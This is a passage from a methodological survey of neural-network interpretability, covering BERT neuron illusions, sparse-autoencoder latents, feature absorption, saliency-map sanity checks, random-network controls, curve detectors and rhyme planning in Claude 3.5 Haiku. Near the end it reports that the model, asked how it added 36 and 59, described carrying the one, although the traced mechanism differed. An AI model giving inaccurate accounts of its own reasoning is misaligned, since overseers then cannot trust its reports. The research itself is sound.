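Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The first is that each collection covers a narrow range of English. The four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy.

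The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences in a given collection that lie farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic. The annotator then sees the topic of a cluster that happens to lie at the edge, even if the direction itself has nothing to do with that topic. In support of this, top sentences resembled their nearest neighbours more closely in the directions that annotators found meaningful than in those they found meaningless.

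The third source is the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. The most sceptical recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous 1.6.

A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top examples. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing even the farthest 10% did not eliminate the illusion. It is still worth checking whether a unit's top examples are also top examples for many other units.

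Some directions did keep a meaning across collections, but most that looked global in a single collection were not. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a word steadily rose or fell from group to group. This was true of 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but of only 1.9% in all four. Chance would give 1.7% in one collection and practically nothing in all four.

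Pooling the collections may be simpler, but a neuron's top ten sentences would then often come largely from one source. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations between two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other comparisons, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any from the other. Reading each collection separately avoids this problem, and sampling the whole activation range would catch some of it.

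It is unclear how far these figures apply to other networks, because the study covers a few dozen directions in one layer of one model, with an informal look at two earlier layers. SAE latents, unlike BERT's neurons, are also inactive on most inputs.

### The Arabic-script latent

*Towards Monosemanticity* gives a good example of a careful reading in its study of latent A/1/3450. The latent comes from an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on a one-layer language model. The hypothesis is that it responds to Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use.

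Bricken and colleagues split the hypothesis into separate claims. Specificity is the claim that the text is usually in Arabic script when the latent is active. Sensitivity is the claim that the latent is usually active when the text is in Arabic script. Machine-learning papers call these precision and recall. Bricken and colleagues also tested how the latent affects the model's output.

Checking either claim on millions of tokens, the short pieces into which a language model divides text, requires an automatic way to label them. Bricken and colleagues gave each token $s$ a score,

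$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which compares how often the token occurs in Arabic-script text with how often it occurs overall. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. A token that occurs nowhere else is therefore about 1/0.0013, or 770, times as common in Arabic text as overall, which gives a score of about 6.6 with natural logarithms. A token that is equally common everywhere scores 0, and one that is rarer in Arabic text has a negative score. This is a proxy, because it judges the token by its statistics and doesn't read the text.

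The latent is highly specific by this measure. Of the tokens on which it is active, 81% are Arabic script, roughly 600 times the share in the data as a whole. The share rises from 25% when the latent barely fires to 98% when its activation is above 5. A researcher who looked only at top examples would have seen an almost perfect detector and missed that most of the faintest activations are on tokens that are not Arabic script.

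Those faint activations could be errors by the latent or by the proxy. Someone has to read the examples where the two disagree to find out which is wrong, because the metrics alone don't show it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent whose direction is at a slight angle to the true feature would behave inconsistently at low activations. But when they read a sample of tokens on which their DNA latent and its proxy disagreed, the latent was right in all but two cases. The proxy accepted only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it missed sequences with a space between groups of letters. For base64, the proxy was too broad, and its correlation with the latent was just 0.38.

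Bricken and colleagues also argue that the faint activations matter less, because a latent's effect on the output of a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of this latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. They admit that the argument is less secure for larger models. It also doesn't help someone who wants to use the latent to detect Arabic text. Ignoring activations below 5 would make 98% of detections correct, but would miss more Arabic text.

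Sensitivity is weaker. In a random sample of examples, the latent didn't fire on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Some Arabic characters take up two tokens, and the latent typically fires only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlates at 0.74 with the proxy. Bricken and colleagues call this substantial, but a correlation combines false positives and misses, so readers can't tell from it what share of Arabic text the latent misses.

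### Latents that miss cases

Whenever the latent did not activate on "al-", a different latent, also specific to Arabic script, was active. Bricken and colleagues noticed that another latent often activates in such gaps, and they treated the gaps as rare. Later work suggests that the gaps are systematic.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. In an SAE trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But it does not activate on the word "short", which the model can spell easily. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

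They then showed that latent 1085 represents "starts with S" in place of latent 6510 on the word "short". They found a direction for "starts with S" using a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. Latent 1085 points only about a fifth as much in this direction as latent 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so its contribution is similar. Ablating latent 1085 harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from latent 1085, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

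They call this feature absorption, and the penalty that keeps most latents inactive causes it. "Short" always starts with S, so the "short" and "starts with S" features form a hierarchy. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and each has length 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents to represent "short", with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the word alone, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is equally exact and the penalty is smaller, so training favours the second solution, even though the "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short".

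Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial dataset with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with a second, broader feature, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Sparser SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and less sparse ones the reverse. It is also hard to predict which inputs a latent will miss. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that fires on 95% of words beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

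Absorption would naturally explain why the Arabic latent misses "al-", because every "al-" in Arabic script is also an example of Arabic script. Confirming this would require showing that the other latent carries the general Arabic direction as well as its own. Either way, a case study that reports only specificity has tested only half of its claim, because it has not measured recall. Lan and colleagues advise checking recall for any latent that supposedly represents a concept, and using interventions to test whether absorption explains the misses.

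Latents can also detect a meaning less reliably in some languages or scripts than in others, with no sign of this in their labels. For most published latents, a language model wrote the label after reading top-activating examples. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected latents in the language model Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a meaning. These latents missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording. Serbian has two alphabets, and the latents missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the two differ only in their letters.

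Karne notes that the fourfold gap is an upper bound, because selecting latents that fire on English and Russian favours those languages. The test also measured activations only at the end of each sentence, so a latent that fired earlier counted as a miss. The comparison between alphabets avoids the selection bias, because neither Serbian version was used to select the latents.

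## Checking that a striking pattern comes from the network

A researcher can check a written hypothesis against examples from several datasets and still describe a pattern unrelated to what the network learned. The pattern may be due to chance, or it may come from the inputs, the architecture or the visualization tool.

### Patterns too complex to be noise

Olah and Jermyn think some qualitative results need no significance test because they show a "signal of structure". They define this as structure in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, "even if we don't understand it". A significance test compares one hypothesis, preferably registered in advance, with a null hypothesis. A researcher who relies on the signal of structure instead notices an elaborate pattern that nobody predicted,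 and rejects noise as an explanation because noise would almost never produce it.

Their first example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells in *Micrographia* (1665). A lens flare can distort an image, but it doesn't produce rows of small walled compartments. The second is DeepDream, a technique from 2015 that repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen a network's activations, until animals and eyes appear in a photograph of clouds. The third is the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, which form a pattern far too orderly to be random, although people can still disagree about what it means.

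By this argument, such evidence counts even if somebody picked it by hand. The cells Hooke reported would be just as real if he had also looked at hundreds of dull objects and not reported them. Suppose noise would produce a certain pattern in one latent out of 1,000. Someone who searches 10,000 latents should expect to find about ten examples, so a single hand-picked one is no evidence against noise. If noise would produce the pattern in only one latent out of a trillion, the same search has roughly a one in 100 million chance of finding even one example by noise alone.

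In practice nobody can calculate these odds, so researchers judge by eye whether a pattern is too striking to be noise. That is safe for Hooke's cells, but not for a theme shared by ten sentences, because annotators in the BERT study sometimes saw shared themes even in randomly drawn sentences. Most case studies of a single latent start from this weaker kind of evidence, so cherry-picking is a concern for them even though it wasn't for Hooke.

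Olah and Jermyn also require the researcher to rule out every other source of the structure, not just noise. This gets harder when several things interact, such as a network and the image it is processing. It is easiest for the curve-detector weights, because no image is involved and a new network's weights are independent random draws. In DeepDream, the starting photograph supplies the layout of the final picture, though not the animals. Olah and Jermyn's own example is saliency maps, whose structure may come mostly from the input.

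### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map is a picture meant to show which pixels mattered for a network's decision. The simplest version colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much the score for the predicted class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Many variants exist, and researchers often preferred the ones that looked better.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on how convincing a map looks. Using the same image, they made one map from a trained network and another from a network with the same architecture but random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should look very different from the random network's map. They tried this on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on smaller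 networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one version of the test, they randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. In the other, they randomised only one layer.

| Method | What the map contains | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The gradient at each pixel | Changes, so it passes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their influence on the class | Changes, so it passes |
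| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values discarded at each layer on the way back to the image | Almost unchanged, so it fails |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Almost unchanged, so it fails |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients averaged between a blank image and the real one, then multiplied by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |

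With the last two methods, the shape of the junco, a small bird in the test image, was still visible in the maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. When they ignored signs and ranked the pixels by strength, the ranking also stayed close to the original. But with the signs kept, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The signed correlation therefore revealed a problem that did not show up in the pictures or the unsigned ranking.

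Multiplication by the input explains much of this. Take four pixels from a drawing of a digit, two from the black background and two from the white stroke, with made-up gradients:

| | Background | Background | Stroke | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
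| Gradient × input, random | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.16 |

Both maps are blank on the background and bright on the stroke, so both show the digit. They differ completely in which stroke pixels count for the class and which count against it, but a map that shows only strength hides this.

The architecture can also favour outlines. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output $S$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

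$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of sky, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At the edge of a wing, the filter fires at some neighbouring positions and not at others, so the gradient changes there and the wing's outline appears. No training is necessary for this. They suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in deep networks. But they also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network at all, and its pictures looked strikingly like some saliency maps. A viewer who expects a bird classifier to attend to the bird will easily mistake its outline for confirmation.

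In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, its Guided Backprop map differed from that of a network trained on the correct labels, but it still marked most of the digit as relevant. Someone who saw only this map would have had little reason to suspect that the labels had been shuffled.

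### When the control itself misleads

Similar maps from a trained and a random network don't always mean that the method ignores the network. In a picture with a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing either network could respond to, so even a perfect method might highlight it both times. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and extend it to ImageNet, where the labelled object is usually alone and in the centre.

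They built tasks in which the right answer depends on one part of the image and the rest is a distraction. In one task, they placed two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes, here the espresso. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, highlighted both photographs on a random network and on one trained on ImageNet but not on this task. On the network trained for the task, it highlighted only the espresso, so it passed this test. Plain gradients gave the same results.

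This evidence consists mainly of example maps judged by eye, which is a weakness when the dispute is about judging maps that way. It is still enough to show that Guided Backprop's maps depend at least partly on the model. The warning about the junco also still holds, because nobody could tell from those pictures whether the weights were trained.

A case study should use an input on which a trained network and an untrained one ought to differ. If the question is whether a supposed dog unit depends on training, a photograph of a dog and a bicycle is a better test than a portrait of a dog. Yona and Greenfeld add that passing may mean little, since both methods passed and the test gave no reason to prefer either. Even a map of random speckles would pass if it changed whenever the weights did.

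### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotions in the photographs. A scan takes measurements at a very large number of points, and the analysis had tested them without correcting for the number of tests.

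*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, reports a counterpart for language models, using BERT with entirely random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with the labels. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not seen. A researcher could have reported these results as the discovery of sentiment features.

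The two errors have different remedies. Correcting for the number of tests would have prevented the error in the salmon study. It can also remove accidental correlations from the BERT analysis, but it wouldn't rule out the probe's result, because the probe works on new sentences. The probe probably works because even a random network assigns each word its own list of numbers. The average over a sentence therefore still carries information about which words are in it, and a probe can learn that "boring" is a bad sign. Only a comparison with random networks can show that the result didn't come from training. SAEs have the same problem, as their latents can look interpretable even in a random transformer (transformers are the type of network behind BERT and other language models).

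The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the field's mistakes into four failure modes:

- Estimation error: the data is limited, so another sample would give a different result.
- Misspecification: no explanation of the kind under consideration fits well, for instance because the researcher looked only at single neurons and the feature is spread over many.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
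- Mismatch between the quantity and the claim: the analysis measured one thing and the conclusion is about another.

The random BERT's probe is mainly an example of the last of these. The experiment measured only whether sentiment is readable from the activations, and it is, even though the network has not learned to represent sentiment. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and calls the removal of dead salmon "a very low bar". That seems right, but many published analyses have never had to meet even that standard.

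### Why correcting for many tests is not enough

Suppose a researcher tests 20 principal components in each of BERT's 12 layers for a correlation with sentiment, for a total of 240 tests. If no component is related to sentiment, each test still has a 5% chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 level, so the researcher should expect 240 × 0.05 = 12 significant results. Those 12 components would look like a credible finding if the researcher illustrated each with a few well-chosen sentences.

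The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each component's p-value must be at or below 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all 240 tests at or below 5%. The divisor includes every test in the researcher's log, even those left out of the paper.

Now suppose one component correlates with sentiment at 0.25 because it partly tracks a handful of emotional words. Over 300 sentences, the probability of a correlation that strong by chance is about 0.00001, far below the corrected threshold, and collecting more sentences would only make it more significant. But the correction accounts only for chance, not for other sources of the pattern. A random network may show the same correlation, since it comes from the words.

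### Comparing with random networks

The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the randomised-network control into a formal test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and gets a score $T$, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then create $B$ random networks of the same architecture, repeat the analysis on each and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

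If 3 out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so even that few can be enough for significance at the 0.05 level. The paper's claim that full randomisation leaves no dead salmon is slightly too strong, because up to one in twenty will still pass the test at that level.

The test changed the results of three ordinary probing experiments, each of which used 100 random networks for comparison. With 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was reliably better than the random networks, although the gap between them grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of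 it is already available from the words and remains after they pass through random layers.

The third experiment used a small language model, Pythia-160m, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The experimenters randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do add to the model's representation of space, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

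Comparing a trained network with a completely random one shows what training contributed anywhere in the model. If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison shows what the layers contributed beyond the embeddings. A researcher who claims that "layer 8 computes the location" needs the second comparison, because with only the first they could credit layer 8 with something the embeddings already contained.

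Researchers who run many tests still have to correct for them, which can require many more random networks. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below about 0.01, so no result could reach the Bonferroni threshold for 240 tests. That would take at least 4,799 random networks. Researchers need far fewer if they repeat the whole search in each random network and compare the strongest of its 240 correlations with the strongest of the 240 in the trained network. Twenty random networks are then enough to test whether the best result stands out.

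The same principle applies to examples chosen by eye. If a researcher picked the clearest of 1,000 latents, the fair comparison is with the clearest of 1,000 latents from a random network, not with a typical one.

### A procedure

Researchers can skip these controls during open exploration, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expressly exempts, but they need them when they want to tell others that the network learned something. The controls usually take little compute, because most don't require retraining the network and some need only a single pass through it.

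1. List everything that went into the picture or number: the inputs, any labels, the architecture, the trained weights, the tool and the person looking.
2. For each item other than the trained weights, choose a control from the table below.
3. Repeat the entire analysis under each control, with the same inputs, settings and amount of searching.
4. Have someone judge the real and control results together without knowing which is which.
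5. Report how far the trained network exceeds the controls, along with its own result.

| Possible source of the pattern | How it arises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The best of many latents or tests looks good by luck | Correct for the number of attempts, then check the pattern on new data |
| The input | Outlines or telling words pass through any network | Run the analysis on the raw pixels or word counts; use inputs in which only one of two objects matters |
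| The architecture | Some structure appears whatever the weights are | Randomise all the weights, several times over |
| Earlier layers or embeddings | The layer under study passes on what it received | Randomise only that layer and those after the embeddings, and keep the embeddings |
| The layer as a whole | Any direction in the layer would show the same pattern, so the chosen neuron isn't special | Replace the neurons with random mixtures of them |
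| The probe | A flexible classifier can fit almost any labels | Retrain it on shuffled labels and test it on new inputs |
| The tool | An optimiser or SAE imposes its own kind of order | Apply it to random numbers with the same average and spread as the activations |
| The observer | People see themes in unrelated examples | Mix real and control examples and hide their origin |

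## Testing a reading with several kinds of evidence

Controls can show that a pattern comes from training, but the researcher may still have described it wrongly. To test the description, they have to work out what else it predicts, then look for a case where a rival description predicts something different.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used several kinds of evidence to interpret a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. The latent was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a list of scientific references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995. To test whether the model was using the latent for this sum or for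 something unrelated, the team replaced it with the latent for 9 + 9, which should change the final 5 to an 8 if the model was adding. The model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than an ablation that made the year wrong, because an ablation could do that for many reasons, while only one of the ten possible final digits fitted the team's prediction.

A good prediction also includes what should stay the same. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues believed that it identifies Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the latents for Dallas, the latents for Texas became weaker, but the latents for naming a capital hardly changed. General damage to the model would probably have weakened both.

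Even a precise prediction can come true because of a flaw in the tool or the data, so researchers try to combine tests that would fail for different reasons. Suppose a wrong description has a one-in-five chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three rely on the same badly labelled photographs, the same errors may let it pass every test, and the chance stays close to 20%. Readers therefore need to know what the tests share to judge how much support they provide together.

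### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Chris Olah noticed in mid-2018 that a group of neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to detect the same curve at different angles. Curves were a useful test case because most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that single neurons detect ears or faces. In 2020, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons are curve detectors, and two later articles developed these arguments in detail.

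| Evidence | Rival description that it counts against | Result that would have supported the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The unit detects clocks, or something else that usually comes with curves | Optimised images without a curve |
| Dataset examples | The unit has another common use at moderate activations | Many moderately activating photographs with some other theme |
| Synthetic curves | The unit responds to any shape with an edge at the right angle | Straight lines or corners that work as well as arcs |
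| Joint tuning | The ten units detect different things that look alike | Rotated photographs that activate no other unit in the family |
| Weights leading into the unit | Something other than curve detection produces the responses | Weights with no orderly relation to the shape of a curve |
| Use by later layers | The rest of the network uses the unit for another purpose | Strong connections mainly to units unrelated to curves |
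| Hand-written weights | The explanation is too vague or incomplete to produce a curve detector | A replica that doesn't respond to curves |

Feature visualisation had already provided evidence against the unit being a clock detector, but the optimiser could miss a second use if it always found the same kind of image. The team therefore added a term that favours differences between the images, and every image still showed a curve. The unit is therefore unlikely to have two equally strong uses, though the method could still miss a weaker one. The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team calls "combing". *Curve Detectors* offers several possible explanations, including that the lines help detect wheel spokes and that they are a side effect of how the network builds the detector, but doesn't settle on one.

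**Dataset examples** are more informative when they are ranked by the unit's values before the network replaces negative values with zero, because they then also show what inhibits the unit. The photographs with the highest values contain curves like the one in the optimised image. Most photographs with values near zero show straight lines or no arc. The photographs with the most negative values contain curves that differ from the unit's orientation by more than 45 degrees. A detector of clocks, or of roundness in general, should not be inhibited by a curve just because the curve faces another way.

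The unit also fired on many photographs that Nick Cammarata, labelling blind, had put in neither the curve nor the imperfect-curve group. To find out why, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 3b:379. The unit's value before the zero cut-off is the sum of these products plus a constant, so each product is exactly what one earlier neuron contributed. The team turned the contributions into pictures, and many showed faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because, after hundreds of images, he was seeing afterimages. The team concluded that the unit sometimes detects curves better than a person does.

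That may be true, but this part of the evidence is circular. The labels were supposed to be a check from outside the network, but when they didn't match the unit's response, the team used the network's own activations to explain why. Most of the unit's input comes from simpler curve and line detectors, so a picture built from that input may well contain a curve even when the unit has misfired. A second person could have relabelled the disputed photographs without seeing the pictures.

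**Synthetic curves** avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows what each drawing contains. The team varied orientation and radius and found that the unit responds to curves across a wide range of radii. It also responds partly to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, so it might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, they drew sharp angles and rounded them off in steps. The strongest response rose with every step, as expected of a curve detector.

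The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The unit may still detect curves, but it doesn't detect them reliably.

**Joint tuning** tests the whole family. The team rotated photographs that activate one unit. That unit's activation gradually fell, and the unit with the next orientation began to fire. This is good evidence that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. It is weaker evidence that the ten neurons cover every orientation, because they leave gaps, which Gorton partly filled with SAE latents. *Curve Detectors* reports that neurons that respond to curves in two orientations also help fill these gaps, so the family of features may cover every orientation even though the ten neurons do not.

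**The weights leading into the unit** give evidence that doesn't depend on any choice of images. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each curve detector in the previous layer to each one in mixed3b. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve positioned to form a longer one. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the same arc are negative. Across the family, the whole pattern rotates with the unit's orientation.

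Olah and colleagues see no sign in these weights of a second cause of firing, but they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Their grids also merge two successive steps of the network into one and ignore the cut-off at zero between them. A serious error from this simplification would show up in the measured activations, which come from the complete network.

**Use by later layers** is the part of the argument that addresses function. Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors' output as one would expect. This evidence depends on having described the later units correctly, which requires the same methods, so a general habit of seeing shapes in optimised images could mislead the researchers about both layers.

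**Hand-written weights** test whether the explanation is complete enough to work. The replica in *Curve Circuits* matches the trained neurons fairly well across a range of radii and orientations. If the explanation had left out an essential step, the replica should have failed. Its success shows that the described algorithm is sufficient for drawn curves, but the trained network could still have additional mechanisms for photographs.

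The seven lines of evidence are independent in some important respects. An unrepresentative set of photographs would affect the dataset examples but not the drawings or the weights. A faulty optimiser could produce misleading images but could not make a hand-built network work. But the same few people proposed the description, labelled the photographs, chose the drawings and judged the results, and Olah and Cammarata did much of the work for both articles. They report that they understood the basics at first glance, so every test came after they had formed their view. Gorton's later study is valuable partly because it comes from outside this group and uses a different tool.

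The claim that curves cause the unit to fire could easily have been refuted, as could the claim about rotated copies. The purity claim was much harder to refute. *Curve Detectors* treats weak responses to edges and angles as a natural result of the algorithm, and most other unexpected responses as labelling errors or noise. Each explanation is plausible, but together they cover nearly everything that could have counted as evidence of a second use. The team could have made purity testable by setting a threshold in advance, such as requiring two independent raters to find a curve in at least 95% of the photographs that activate the unit above a certain level.

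Few units will be studied this closely. Olah and colleagues say the seven methods work for other features with some adjustment, but drawing test images takes more effort for features in later layers. For a unit that detects dog heads from any angle, they suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head. They think feature visualisation and dataset examples together already make quite a strong argument. Someone with only a few days to study a unit should probably add tests that share little with these two, such as showing it drawings and examining its weights, before adding a second test that uses photographs.

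### Planning a rhyme

Many claims about language models concern a process that runs over several words, and no unit in these models has a purpose that can be drawn as neatly as a curve. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A language model produces one token at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" before starting the line and then writing towards it. The team expected the model to improvise, but the completed couplet would look the same either way.

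To see what led to "rabbit", they computed an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the steps that lead from a particular prompt to a particular output. They couldn't draw a readable one from the model's own neurons, because most of those have several unrelated uses. They therefore built a replacement model:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million latents, few of which are active at once.
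2. They kept the original model's attention patterns for the prompt, which determine how information moves between tokens, and treated them as fixed.
3. They added error terms to make up the difference between the replacement and the original on this prompt. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they show how much the latents miss.
4. They traced the influence of each active latent on the others and on the output, and removed the weak connections.
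5. They read examples of text for the remaining latents, labelled them and grouped those with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for "rabbit", several important latents were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Latents for the sound of "it" activated latents for words with a matching ending, including "rabbit" and "habit". These contributed to "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues treat this apparent plan as a hypothesis about the original model, because the graph describes the replacement model.

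They tested the hypothesis by changing activations in the original model:

| Intervention | Result | Rival description that it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the latents for planned words or rhymes at the line break, or inject others | The probabilities of the possible final words changed as expected | The latents accompany the choice of word but don't affect it |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and inject "green", trying one token after another | Only the change at the line break had an effect | Injecting a word anywhere makes the model more likely to produce it |
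| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break and examine the middle of the line | The wording changed to fit "habit" | The model picks a rhyme early but writes the line without using it |
| Inject "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems | The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases | The effect is peculiar to the carrot couplet |

The test in the middle of the line is the most important for deciding whether "planning" is the right word. In the graph for the word "like", the latents for "rabbit" promote latents for comparisons, and "like a starving rabbit" is a comparison. If the model had only shortlisted some rhymes, we would not expect removing one of them to change the middle of the line.

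If the team injected both words into each poem, the 70% corresponds to 35 of 50 lines, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The test used only two words. One published example of success is a line that ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so it is unclear how strictly the team counted. That line also suggests that the latents represent the idea of a rabbit at least as much as the word.

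Injection also tests only whether the model can write towards a word that somebody else has chosen, not how often it chooses one by itself. The model can evidently do this even when that word doesn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", the injected model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The team found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether the model was improvising in the others or the transcoder had no latent for the planned word.

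The graph and the interventions are less independent than the curve evidence. Both use the same latents and labels, so a wrong label would affect both. Some agreement between them is also automatic, because the method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so changes in latents before that layer must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and give the most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the interventions, so they could not regroup latents to suit the results.

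The claim about the carrot couplet could have been refuted, for example if intervening at the line break had no effect or if the same interventions worked equally well at every token. The claim that the model plans in general was harder to refute, because if the team found no planning latents for a poem, they could attribute the absence to a failure of the transcoder. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes. They therefore present the studies only as proof that such mechanisms exist.

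The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show how the model retrieves the plan from the line break when it writes the later words. In the same paper's case study of opposites in several languages, a crucial step seems to work by changing where attention goes, and the graph doesn't show it.

Other researchers have since examined rhyme planning without using this transcoder. *What's the Plan?* uses much simpler steering techniques and reports that they can change the rhyme in many models. This result is useful support because a faulty latent in Anthropic's transcoder could not have produced it.

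*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter definition, under which a model plans only if it has a representation that helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple sentences. For example, a representation of "accountant" caused the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it, and ablating that representation changed the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering the models towards a planned word produced some planning, with more in larger models.

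This fits the carrot couplet, which passes the stricter test because the middle of the line changed. It also suggests that the couplet may be unusual and that a high success rate after injection does not reliably indicate what models do without injection.

Asking the model would not have been enough to test the reading, because a model's description of its own method is at best another hypothesis. When the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. The graph instead showed one pathway estimating the sum and another working out its last digit.

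### The global-workspace study

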